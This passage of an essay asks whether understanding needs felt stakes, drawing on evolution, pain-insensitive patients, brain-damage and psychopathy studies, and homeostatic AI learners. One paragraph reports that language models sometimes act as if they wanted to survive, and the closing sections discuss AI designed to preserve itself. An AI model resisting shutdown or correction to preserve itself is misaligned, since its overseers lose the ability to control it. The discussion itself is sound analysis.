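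Hledík, Barton and Tkačik have since proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). If selection on each gene is weak, information can accumulate faster than the early formulas allowed, by a factor as large as the size of the population. Roughly, if one gene determines which animals become parents, a thousand choices of parent all provide the same information, but if many genes each have a slight influence, the choices can provide different information. With 10,000 breeding animals and small differences in fitness, the limit is about 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues think real populations are unlikely to have kept up such a rate for long, because some selection is strong and conditions change.

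All this information is about which forms of a gene go with leaving more offspring. Maynard Smith says in *The Concept of Information in Biology* that a gene has its sequence because of the effects it produced under past selection. So a geneticist who knew enough might work out from the tongue receptor that something bitter used to kill these animals, but the animals can't read their own genes. Even if the population gained information a thousand times faster, none of its members would be any closer to knowing why bitter food is dangerous.

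### How learning within a life guides selection

Animals also learn during their lives, and what they learn can affect selection even though they don't pass it on through their genes. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this with a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each organism had 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements was useful. An organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so selection could not favour organisms that were closer to the useful arrangement.

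Each connection had its own gene, which could make the connection correct, make it wrong, or leave it open for the organism to set by guessing. At the start, each gene had a one in four chance of being correct, a one in four chance of being wrong, and a one in two chance of being open. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms would have had no wrong connections, and only those could succeed. Each organism made up to 1,000 guesses. An organism born with the right arrangement scored 20, one that found it on guess 500 scored 10.5, and one that never found it scored 1. The higher an organism's score, the more likely it was to become a parent. Offspring inherited their parents' genes but not the settings their parents had guessed.

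Suppose an organism has ten correct genes and ten open ones. There are 1,024 ways to set the open connections, so it has about a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one in 1,000 guesses. Selection can favour its genes even though they specify only half the answer. *How to Shift Bias* reports an average score of about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected score of about 1 without learning. The wrong genes disappeared, but many genes stayed open, because an organism with only a few connections left to guess finds the right settings almost at once.

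Hinton and Nowlan reported that a population without learning never solved the problem, but Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that it can. They started with half the genes correct instead of a quarter, and in 14 of 100 runs the fully correct set of genes took over a population of non-learners within 150 generations. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, returned to the original proportions and continued each run until one form of every gene had taken over. The fully correct set won with a probability of about 0.17 when the organisms could learn, and about one in ten million when they couldn't. Learning therefore made an enormous difference, though Fontanari and Santos point out that Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 run had shown only that selection favours the ability to learn.

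No organism in the simulation dies from a wrong guess. Hinton and Nowlan write that one attempt at learning can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a whole new organism, and takes far fewer resources. But they add in a footnote that the organism has to recognise when it has found the right arrangement, or it would keep guessing. They assume this ability in the simulation. A real animal would have to inherit it before learning could help selection in this way.

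### Pain, fear and taste as stand-ins for death

Animals inherit a tendency to have feelings such as pain, fear and disgust because these feelings helped their ancestors survive. An animal learns from them to act differently next time. A burn hurts long before it kills, so an animal that feels pain can learn about fire from a small injury.

Selection also seems to have shaped what animals learn from these signals. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. They made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but took little notice of the light and the noise. The shocked rats did the reverse. Food is much more likely than a flashing light to cause sickness, and the rats apparently didn't have to learn this from experience.

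Michael Cook and Susan Mineka found something similar in laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that were not afraid of snakes. The monkeys became afraid of snakes after watching videos of other monkeys panicking at one, but they did not become afraid of flowers when the videos were edited so that the panic appeared to be at flowers. This is fairly good evidence that ancestral deaths can leave an animal with a bias that it would not get from the videos alone. A program trained on the same videos, with no other information about snakes or flowers, would have learned either fear equally well. But the bias is useful only where snakes are more dangerous than flowers. The monkeys inherit it without the reason for it, so a monkey faced with a harmless snake and a poisonous flower would be worse off for having it.

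These signals stop predicting death when an animal's surroundings change faster than selection can respond. Antifreeze, for example, tastes sweet but kills dogs. The northern quoll, a small Australian marsupial, eats frogs, and it began eating poisonous cane toads after people brought them to Australia in 1935. A large toad usually kills a quoll before it can learn to avoid them. Stephanie O'Donnell and colleagues therefore fed young quolls small dead toads containing a chemical that causes nausea, so that the quolls could learn from getting sick instead of dying. After their release, these quolls survived longer than untrained ones because they were more likely to leave live toads alone.

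This experiment shows that a teaching signal can carry very little information about the danger it protects against. The chemical caused the trained quolls' nausea, not the toad's own poison, so they would have learned to avoid toads just as well if toads had been harmless. A hot chilli also causes a false alarm in people, because it activates the same receptors as scalding heat, but a person can find out that nothing is burning and choose to eat another. The experiment doesn't show that an animal can learn to avoid toads without a felt stake, because the nausea gave the quolls one.

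### Selection and gradient descent

The error signal that trains a neural network also changes its later behaviour, although the network need not feel anything. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes both natural selection and gradient descent as blindly adjusting something inside a system until its outward behaviour meets a requirement. The two processes make this adjustment in different ways, but neither requires any understanding of the behaviour it produces.

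Suppose a program predicts how dangerous a food is by multiplying its bitterness by a single parameter, *w*. A berry has a bitterness of 1 and a danger of 1, but *w* is 0.2, so the program predicts a danger of only 0.2. The error, measured as the square of the difference, is 0.64. Its slope with respect to *w* is 2 × (0.2 − 1), or −1.6, which is negative, so raising *w* would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises *w* by 0.16, to 0.36. Training a large network does the same for billions of parameters at once. In a population of animals with an equally weak dislike of bitterness, a death would not shift the survivors' genes towards a stronger dislike. Some animals would have to be born with a stronger dislike by chance, and then leave more offspring.

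Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in how much they can store. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up more than a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. The site also says that selection on our ancestors could learn only a handful of bits per generation. The limit that Hledík and colleagues proved suggests that this estimate may be too low, but it doesn't remove the difference in storage. Selection has the advantage, mentioned in a footnote on the site, that it can try out new ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed design.

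Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, thinks the most important difference between evolution and AI training is what they select for. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he argues that every ancestor of a living animal had to survive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else that animals do. AI developers keep whatever parameters, designs and training methods do well at a task, regardless of whether the system itself lasts. He also says that a failed organism contributes nothing to evolution beyond the removal of its genes, whereas even a useless step in gradient descent leaves information that helps with the next one. This contrast is weaker than it seems, because selection gains its information by removing genes, as the litter of 16 shows.

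Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, which people select for being useful and pleasing. He accepts that language models sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, but thinks they can learn this behaviour from human writing. He also thinks developers can change it more easily than a basic drive. He allows that some kinds of training could produce self-preserving behaviour, so his claim is about what happens by default.

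The comparison with domestic animals is partly helpful. Breeders started with wolves, which could already feel pain, so a sheepdog bred for a farmer's purposes still feels pain when a sheep kicks it. Developers start with random numbers, so anything in a model that resembles a drive must come from its training. This is a good reason to doubt that current models have anything like an animal's stake in staying alive. But this argument is about what motivates models, and a system that nobody selected for survival could still learn why survival matters to a sheepdog.

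### Whether selection built the capacity to care

Defenders of the argument from selection can accept that no one learns from dying, but reply that selection did something more important by producing creatures that care what happens, much as Spivak describes the body as a record of who died and who thrived. On this reply, the mother who swallows the quinine learned what it does from other people, but she could see why that mattered only because she already cared whether she and her child lived.

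The small size of the genome gives this reply some support. No genome could list every poison, cliff and treacherous friend an animal might meet, so selection had to rely on general solutions such as pain, attachment and fear, and leave the details to learning. Honesty may be another such solution, like the friendship described in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when they could lie safely.

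If this is right, it explains why selection has sometimes produced caring and why training, which has far more space to work with, might not. But engineers can limit the space in a network without putting it in danger. And death doesn't reliably lead to caring about others, since male lions routinely kill the cubs of other males.

The reply also has to connect caring with understanding, but according to the same site, one can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, and understand friendliness without being truly friendly. The comparison with drunkenness supports only the claim about prediction, and someone could predict what friends do without grasping why betraying one is bad. But if grasping that depends on caring, then people who share the usual history of selection but were born without some of the feelings it normally produces should understand less about why those feelings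 matter.

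## People who feel no pain, lack moral emotion or risk nothing

GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* estimates that about one person in a million is born unable to feel pain. The nerves that should detect injury are missing or don't work. These people have the same evolutionary history as everyone else and face more danger than most, but they lack one of the feelings that usually warn of it. If understanding why pain is bad requires having felt it, they should understand it less well than other people do. Other people seem to lack guilt, or the unease that normally comes with a reckless choice. Experimenters can also give ordinary people something to lose for half an hour and test whether they think better.

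### Judging a pain one has never felt

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people born unable to feel pain with people who feel it normally. Neurocritic describes the tasks in *Misery and Empathy* (2006). The 12 patients showed no discomfort when researchers pinched them hard or applied heat of 50°C. They rated from 1 to 10 how painful another person would find things like a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings did not differ from the comparison group's, and they saw pain in people's faces about as readily.

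They did less well with video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which they could neither see the victim's face nor hear any cries. Their ratings were lower on average and varied more, and the clips upset them less. The patients' ratings, unlike the comparison group's, depended strongly on how much emotional empathy a person had. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people without a normal experience of pain can recognise others' pain and feel for them, but may badly underestimate it when they lack both emotional cues and enough empathy.

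The clips are the harder test because a person can answer the questionnaire from hearsay. Patients would have heard that dentists' drills hurt, but nobody had told them how much it hurts to fall off a bar the way someone did in a clip. So having felt pain seems to help people predict how painful an unfamiliar injury will be. But the tasks tested only such predictions, not whether people understood what is bad about pain. Someone could rate the drill correctly while thinking of pain as whatever makes people shout.

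Doctors' reports of how these patients behave are a little more informative. According to GeneReviews, they typically learn that other people feel pain and tend to respond to it normally, which suggests that other people's pain moves them. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan, aged 4 to 14, who had never felt pain. The older ones knew which things ought to hurt, and acted as if in pain after football tackles. The acting is not very impressive, since it only requires them to predict what other people expect.

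Danziger and two colleagues later scanned the brains of patients who were watching others in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded in both the patients and the comparison group. Both regions are also active when people are in pain themselves. The Psychologist reports that higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, but only in the patients. Danziger and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on perspective-taking because they couldn't simulate the sensation. The scans don't show that the patients felt the others' pain, because the insula responds to many things besides pain.

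In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, the pain researcher Marco Loggia asks how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anybody can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. Most people, like the patients, have never felt certain kinds of pain. A defender of the argument from selection will say that the man has had toothache, and that the patients have been frightened, lonely or bereaved, so they all know what it is like for something to be awful and can use that to understand other harms. This is plausible, and it would mean that people can understand why a particular harm matters without having felt it, but it leaves open whether they need to have felt some harm.

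### Warning a child who feels no pain

Teaching children with the condition about danger may not protect them as well as pain would. Contact, a British charity for families with disabled children, says that looking after them involves teaching them what is dangerous, and GeneReviews recommends educating patients to prevent self-inflicted injuries. The evidence on how well this works comes from clinical experience rather than controlled trials, and much of it is discouraging.

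Brand (1993), a surgeon's memoir of working with people who could not feel pain, describes Tanya, a girl who bit off the tip of a finger before she was two and painted with the blood. Her parents spent months trying to convince her not to bite her fingers, but she laughed at their threats and found that she could get her way by lifting a finger to her teeth. By eleven she had lost both legs, partly because she refused to wear proper shoes. Paul Brand warned his other patients who felt no pain never to stop thinking about how they might be hurting themselves, but he admits that his warnings failed. He found one of these patients, James, sitting across a hot car engine on the stumps of his legs, leaning on a sharp-edged wrench.

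Cox and colleagues began their research because of a boy who performed street theatre by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a house roof. They cite him as an example of someone who failed to learn to avoid severe risks because he felt no pain.

Neither case shows that the child didn't understand the danger. Tanya was a toddler when the biting began, and it got her what she wanted. The boy presumably got an audience. Some affected children would be hard to teach in any case, because one of the common genetic forms often involves intellectual disability and impulsive behaviour. GeneReviews says that few men with the condition are older than 20, and links this to picking fights, extreme sports and other risk-taking. Yet clinicians report that affected women tend to be cautious. The women can't feel pain either,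 so its absence can't fully explain the men's recklessness.

Most of Brand's patients had leprosy, which destroys the nerves gradually, so they had grown up feeling pain and knew what it was. Many of them neglected their injuries too. José, who sold furniture, refused to wear orthopaedic shoes because customers might guess he was ill and he would lose his job. Brand showed him an image of his foot in which an inflamed toe glowed white, and told him he might lose the toe. José listened politely, and over the next few years lost most of his toes. He seems to have understood the warning and decided that his job mattered more, though Brand describes this as not caring.

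Brand's team then spent five years and more than a million dollars on a substitute for pain. Sensors in a glove or sock detected dangerous pressure, and an earpiece hummed, buzzed or shrieked in response. Patients who wanted to finish a job ignored the sound, so the team replaced it with an electric shock to the armpit, where leprosy usually leaves sensation intact. One volunteer was loosening a rusted bolt when the shock made him jerk back. He disconnected the wire under his arm, forced the bolt and reconnected the wire. Brand concluded that no warning would work if the patient could switch it off.

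This is good evidence about what pain adds for people who already know the danger. Charles could predict that the wrench would injure his hand, and he had volunteered for a project meant to prevent such injuries. Ordinary pain would have made him stop whether or not he thought about why. Brand's grandson, a baby too young to understand anything about pins, pulled his finger away from one. The shock gave Charles a stake he could feel at the time, but it didn't make him look after his hand. Brand says the patients resented the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule.

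Information did sometimes change patients' behaviour. One patient who smoked ignored Brand's advice until he watched his fingers on the same kind of heat image while he had a cigarette. As the nicotine narrowed his blood vessels, his fingers cooled and vanished from the screen, and he never smoked again. At Brand's hospital in Louisiana, surgeons carried out 27 amputations in the six years before a campaign against injuries and none in the next few years. But the campaign included regular scans, splints and early treatment as well as teaching, so we cannot tell how much the teaching contributed.

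### A man who knew what to do

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that feelings about past outcomes normally guide people's decisions. Suppose someone once lent money to a cousin and wasn't repaid. When the cousin asks for another loan, the lender's stomach tightens before they have worked out the odds of getting the money back. Damasio calls such a reaction a somatic marker. His hypothesis is that the body, or the brain's simulation of it, partly repeats its reaction to the earlier bad outcome, which biases the person against an option that might lead to another. He thinks the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, connects the option with the reaction. If so, people with damage there should still be able to describe the likely consequences of a choice, but the description shouldn't affect them much.

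*Impaired social response reversal* (2000) calls a man known as E.V.R. probably the best-documented patient of this kind. He had been a successful professional until a tumour grew in this part of his brain. After surgeons removed it, he remained highly intelligent, but he could not keep a job, lost his savings in a foolish business venture and divorced twice.

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio published tests of his social knowledge in 1991. He had to think of ways to deal with awkward situations, such as having broken his wife's flowerpot, and to say what might follow if a bank teller handed someone too much money. He also discussed moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. He did as well as or better than healthy adults on all of these tasks. Damasio writes that at the end of one session, after listing many possible actions, the patient said he still wouldn't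 know what to do.

The flowerpot and bank tasks test prediction. The dilemmas come closer to testing understanding, since E.V.R. had to give reasons and apply them to cases he hadn't met. His life outside the laboratory showed how little this reasoning moved him. But he is one man, and the tests were all verbal. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), 20 patients with damage in this region were worse than 23 healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine patients with damage higher up and to the side were not. So E.V.R. may have been unusual, or he may have lacked a kind of social knowledge that verbal tests don't measure.

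### Four decks of cards

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised what is now called the Iowa gambling task to study such patients' decisions more closely. A player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. In two of the decks, every card wins $100 in play money, but penalties on some cards average $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card wins only $50, but penalties average $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually move to the second pair of decks, while patients with ventromedial damage mostly keep choosing from the first.

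In 1997, the researchers compared ten healthy players with six patients. They measured how much the players sweated and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and to choose well, before they could say which decks were bad. Seven of them eventually worked out how the decks differed. Three of the patients also worked this out but still chose badly, and none of the patients sweated before reaching for a bad deck.

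Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this account in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004). They asked healthy players more specific questions, such as how good each deck was and how much it would win or lose on average. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say that the decks they chose were better, so there was no need to suppose that an unconscious bodily signal was guiding them. Maia and McClelland also noted that the bad decks look better at first, in one case because the first penalty doesn't come until the ninth card. A patient might therefore develop an early preference and be unable to reverse it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by putting penalties near the top of the bad decks, and found that patients with ventromedial damage then chose as well as healthy players.

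These results considerably weaken the claim that feeling comes before knowledge, but three patients did choose decks they knew were bad. If the patients couldn't drop an old preference, their choices may have had more to do with habit than with not minding losses, as when someone who has moved house drives to the old address. The money was also not real. The game shows at most that a person can predict a loss without its changing their choices. E.V.R.'s bankruptcy is better evidence of this, because he lost his own savings.

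These patients all grew up with normal feelings, so their cases don't refute the claim that people need stakes to acquire understanding. E.V.R. may have learned why people mind betrayal and broken promises when these still upset him. If so, someone who suffered the same damage as a baby should lack the knowledge as well as the feelings.

### Damage in infancy

In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Like E.V.R., they had normal basic mental abilities, behaved very badly towards other people, and took little account of the future consequences of their decisions. Punishment and other attempts to change their behaviour had failed. Unlike E.V.R., they also did badly on the tests of social and moral reasoning. They reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, largely in terms of avoiding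 punishment.

This is the best human evidence for the causal claim. It suggests that people learn moral reasons partly by feeling the consequences of their actions, and that they can keep those reasons after the feelings have gone. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found something similar in a larger but still small group in 2014. Patients whose ventromedial damage dated from childhood were more willing to approve of harming others for their own benefit than patients injured as adults were.

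But brain damage can affect more than feeling. Fellows and Farah's version of the card game suggests that the same region is also needed for changing a preference when its results change. A child who can't do this may learn less from correction, even if the correction is upsetting. People born without pain are a cleaner test of what happens when one feeling is absent from the start, because their brains are otherwise largely normal, at least in some genetic forms of the condition. They still grow up knowing that a tooth drilled without a painkiller would hurt, which favours the view that people can learn about pain from others.

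### Two ways of asking about right and wrong

Psychopaths, in the clinical sense, are callous, manipulative and impulsive, and show little remorse. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* reports that they work out what others think and feel at least as well as most people, but lack emotional reactions and sympathy. This suggests that they could explain why cruelty is wrong while feeling nothing about it, though researchers disagree about whether they can.

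The main test relies on a distinction that most children make by about the age of four. They judge that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but that talking in class is wrong only if the teacher forbids it. Psychologists call the first kind of rule moral and the second conventional. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), James Blair gave ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all from secure hospitals, short stories about children breaking both kinds of rule. He asked whether each act was permissible, how bad it was, why it was bad, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

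The other offenders distinguished moral rules from conventions, but the psychopaths largely didn't. They treated conventions as moral rules, saying that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair had expected them to do the opposite and treat moral rules as conventions. He suggested that they wanted to look reformed. The psychopaths were also less likely than the other offenders to say that an act was wrong because the victim suffered.

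Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl thought that prisoners' wish to look reformed spoiled the test. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), they told 109 prisoners that people had judged eight of sixteen acts to be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked which eight. A prisoner could not make a good impression by condemning everything, because he had to put eight acts in the other group. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of those scores did.

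The second test is larger and removes an obvious reason to answer insincerely. But a prisoner can sort the acts correctly just by knowing what other people think, so it tests prediction. Blair came closer to testing understanding by asking why an act was wrong, which Aharoni and colleagues didn't do. Their result therefore counts against the claim that psychopaths can't tell which rules are moral, but it doesn't affect Blair's finding about victims. That finding rests on 20 people, and someone who doesn't mention the victim may still know that the victim matters.

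In 2018, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the results of many studies and found only a weak relation between psychopathy and moral judgement. Psychopathy is much more strongly related to behaviour, since callousness and lack of remorse are part of how clinicians diagnose it. Most psychopaths seem to know roughly what others know about right and wrong, but to be less moved by it. Whether they fully understand it depends partly on how we define understanding. On Dishaw's view, a psychopath who can say why a robbery harms the shopkeeper, but doesn't see that as a reason not to rob him, lacks some understanding, as the hedge fund manager did.

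### A shock that never came

People who feel things normally can fear something that has never happened to them. In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues attached an electrode to volunteers and told them that they might get a shock when they saw a square of one colour, but not when they saw another. The volunteers never got a shock, but they sweated more when they saw the threatening colour, and scans showed more activity in the left amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear.

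Within minutes, the volunteers came to feel a stake that they had only been told about. This is close to a test of whether a described stake can move people, though the volunteers had nothing to choose between. It shows little about understanding, since they had only one sentence to understand. They also had more than the description to go on, because they could feel the electrode, believed that the shock might come, and had been hurt by other things before. A person who reads that a berry kills is in a similar position. Neither resembles a learner that has read about shocks but has no body to attach an electrode to.

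Feeling a shock, or watching someone else get one, does add something to being told about it. In 2004, Andreas Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a photograph of a face by pairing it with shocks, by letting them watch someone else get shocks, or by telling them about the shocks. All three methods worked when people could see the face clearly. When the researchers flashed the face too briefly for anyone to notice it, only those who had felt the shock or watched someone else get it still reacted. Fear learned from words alone seems to depend on consciously recognising the danger. That may matter when there is no time to think, but it isn't obviously a disadvantage for understanding why something is dangerous, since an explanation also has to be conscious.

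### Five mice and a month's income

Experimenters can also vary what depends on a choice, rather than the feelings of the person choosing. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets showed people two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. Participants were told that a machine was about to give the five a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. No shocks were delivered, but the participants didn't know that. Of 192 people who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button. Of 83 others who only read about the situation, 66 per cent said they would press it. People's answers to the usual imaginary dilemmas, in which one person must die to save several, did not predict what they did in front of the mice.

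The two groups presumably made the same prediction, since both knew how many mice each choice would hurt. Using real mice seems to have changed how strongly people felt about the outcome, or whether they were willing to take responsibility for it, but nothing suggests that it helped them understand why pain is bad for mice. Only the mice stood to suffer, so the experiment shows that people respond to a present harm to somebody else, not that they need to risk anything themselves.

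Real consequences don't always make people behave better, either. In an experiment that Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues published in 2012, people could keep money by letting a stranger receive electric shocks. Those who faced the real choice kept much more than people who only imagined it said they would. The chance to gain money seems to have led participants to act against a reason they could state clearly.

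In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested whether people with more at stake think harder and so get more things right. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong. Some students were paid nothing for correct answers, some could win the usual small sums, and some could win a hundred times as much, which was more than a month's income. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

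With the very large reward, students spent about 40 per cent longer on the questions, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all, depending on the type of question. The largest improvements came on questions that students tended to get wrong by trusting their first thought. Experts had predicted more improvement, but the reward did not come close to eliminating any of the four biases that Enke and colleagues examined.

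So a large immediate stake made people try harder without giving them what they needed to find the answer. This fits badly with the idea that understanding comes from currently having a lot to lose. But the experiment measured reasoning about cards and numbers, and a student may fail to work out the price of a ball and still know why losing a month's income would be a disaster. Enke and colleagues also varied the stakes only within a session shorter than an afternoon, while the argument from selection is about the effects of having something to lose over a lifetime or many generations.

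### Taking away one feeling at a time

None of these studies includes a person with no stakes at all. People born without pain can still be afraid, ashamed or hungry. E.V.R. had money to lose and went bankrupt. A psychopath may care nothing for the shopkeeper, but he minds going to prison. The students who were paid nothing for correct answers still had rent to pay. All these people also have mortal bodies, and brains that evolved in ancestors who had a great deal to lose. The studies therefore concern particular felt stakes, and stakes that an experimenter added or removed.

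Even if people can know about pain without having felt it, and can explain moral reasons without feeling guilt, it doesn't follow that they could do without every other feeling too. A person can live without one kidney but not without both. The patients in Danziger's study who judged the accidents best were high in emotional empathy, which suggests that other feelings partly made up for their lack of memories of pain. Someone with no feelings couldn't compensate in this way.

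The two adults with brain damage from infancy reasoned poorly about morality, but this doesn't show that a learner with no feelings would reason even worse. They had to learn with damaged human brains, and a human brain may depend on feeling in ways that another kind of learner need not. Similarly, a child who has lost her sight can't learn to read from print, but she can learn from Braille, so her inability to read print doesn't show that reading requires eyes.

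Researchers can't raise a child who has nothing to lose, nor could they compare her with an otherwise identical child who has something to lose. With an artificial learner, they can at least try to add a stake while keeping everything else the same.

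## Artificial learners built with something to lose

When an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, training corrects it, but the mistake doesn't weaken the program or bring it closer to its end. A few researchers have built learners whose mistakes are meant to have these effects. Most are small simulations with a handful of possible actions, so they can show how a need changes what a learner does, but they reveal little about how it comes to grasp reasons.

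### Reward as relief from a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer decides how much reward each outcome earns, so food might be worth ten points whenever the agent eats it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, made the reward depend on what the agent needs. Their agent has internal quantities, such as energy and temperature, and each has a set point, the level that would be ideal. The agent's drive is its distance from its set points:

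D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

Here h₁ is the current level of one quantity, h₁* is its set point, and *n* and *m* control how fast the drive grows with distance from the set point. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose the agent regulates only its energy, with a set point of 50, and that *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, which makes the drive the square of its distance from the set point. A meal adds 20 units. If the agent is hungry, with 20 units, the meal cuts its drive from 900 to 100 and earns a reward of 800. At 10 units, the same meal earns 1,200. At 50 units the agent is full, so the meal raises its drive from 0 to 400 and the reward is −400. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review work with such agents in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* and note more generally that what rewards a hungry organism punishes an overfed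 one. Needs also compete, so if the agent with 20 units of energy is also 40 units short of water, the meal earns only about 233.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which collects as much of this reward as it can also stays as close as it can to its set points, provided that it counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by *γ*, a number below 1, the total reward over a long life comes to

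D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the later drives. If it didn't discount, the gains and losses along the way would cancel out, and an agent that starved itself almost to death and then recovered would earn as much as one that had stayed well fed.

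The agent doesn't have to come near death to learn to avoid it. In one simulation, it started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit either way on each trial, without knowing which way was better. Each step away from the set point was slightly punished, so the agent became less likely to step that way again. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals may learn in this way to avoid lethal states they have never been in. This works only if things get steadily worse before the lethal state, as they do when something burns, so it would not protect a dog that likes the taste of antifreeze.

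The reward also depends on the agent's estimate of how far an outcome will meet its need. In an older experiment that the model reproduces, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water to drink, but not a key that sent the same amount of water straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals judge from taste how much good a drink or a meal will do them, and that saccharin misleads them. If so, animals make such estimates because they have real needs, but they learn from the estimates. An engineer could build a program that makes the estimates without having the needs.

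### A network that adjusts its own learning rate

Hunger changes what that agent finds rewarding, but it doesn't damage the agent's ability to learn. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) wanted to put that ability at risk. Their network classifies images such as handwritten digits, and the digits can raise or lower its learning rate, which is how far each error shifts its parameters. A network that recognises the digits correctly can use them to keep its learning rate at a suitable level, much as an animal that can tell berries apart can eat the right ones.

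Man and colleagues tested the network while the correct labels kept changing. If 3 and 8 swap labels, for example, the right answer to a picture of a 3 becomes "8", and the network has to unlearn the old answer. Over 20 repetitions, they compared it with one whose learning rate stayed constant. The network with needs did slightly worse when the labels were stable, but far better with 500 swaps in each pass through the training images. That is about one swap for every 120 images in the standard set of 60,000 digits.

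It isn't clear that vulnerability produced this gain. The network also tests candidate learning rates on recent images and keeps a change only if it improves performance. Constant relabelling favours a learner that can find a higher rate when it needs one, so the search might have helped just as much without the digits. One could check this by building a network that proposes changes at random and tests them in the same way, but Man and colleagues did not run this comparison. Nor did they compare their network with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the size of each step automatically.

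It is also doubtful whether a mistake can harm this network. Poison harms an animal even if the animal takes it for food, but in the network's pseudocode, the effect on the learning rate depends on how the network classifies the digit. Suppose that 7s raise the rate and 2s lower it. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, it tries a higher rate, as it would for a real 7, and goes back to the old rate if the new one does worse on recent images. The mistake can waste a chance to improve, and an unlucky test may occasionally let a bad change through, but the 2 itself does no damage. This seems closer to a program tuning its settings than to an animal eating the wrong berry. A 2024 abstract of *Need is All You Need* more cautiously claims only that adding vulnerability "can confer some benefits", but it still attributes those benefits to vulnerability.

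### From mortality to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make a much more ambitious case for vulnerable machines. Damasio is one of the group. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A physical agent is part of its surroundings, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs and whatever it makes decisions with.
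2. Unless it acts, it drifts towards states from which it cannot recover.
3. To last, it has to keep many possible futures open and keep some control over which of them comes about.
4. Doing this for long requires causal models of itself, the world and other agents.
5. Other agents can widen or narrow its possible futures, so it has reason to protect them, and it may come to treat them as part of itself.

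Christov-Moore and colleagues call control over a variety of possible futures "empowerment". A dead agent has none, because whatever it does leads to the same state, so dying means losing options by definition. They argue for the other steps but ran no experiments, and the experiments they cite as support test only parts of the argument.

The step to causal models is plausible, but mortality is at most one way to acquire them, because the theorem Richens and colleagues proved applies to agents that cannot die.

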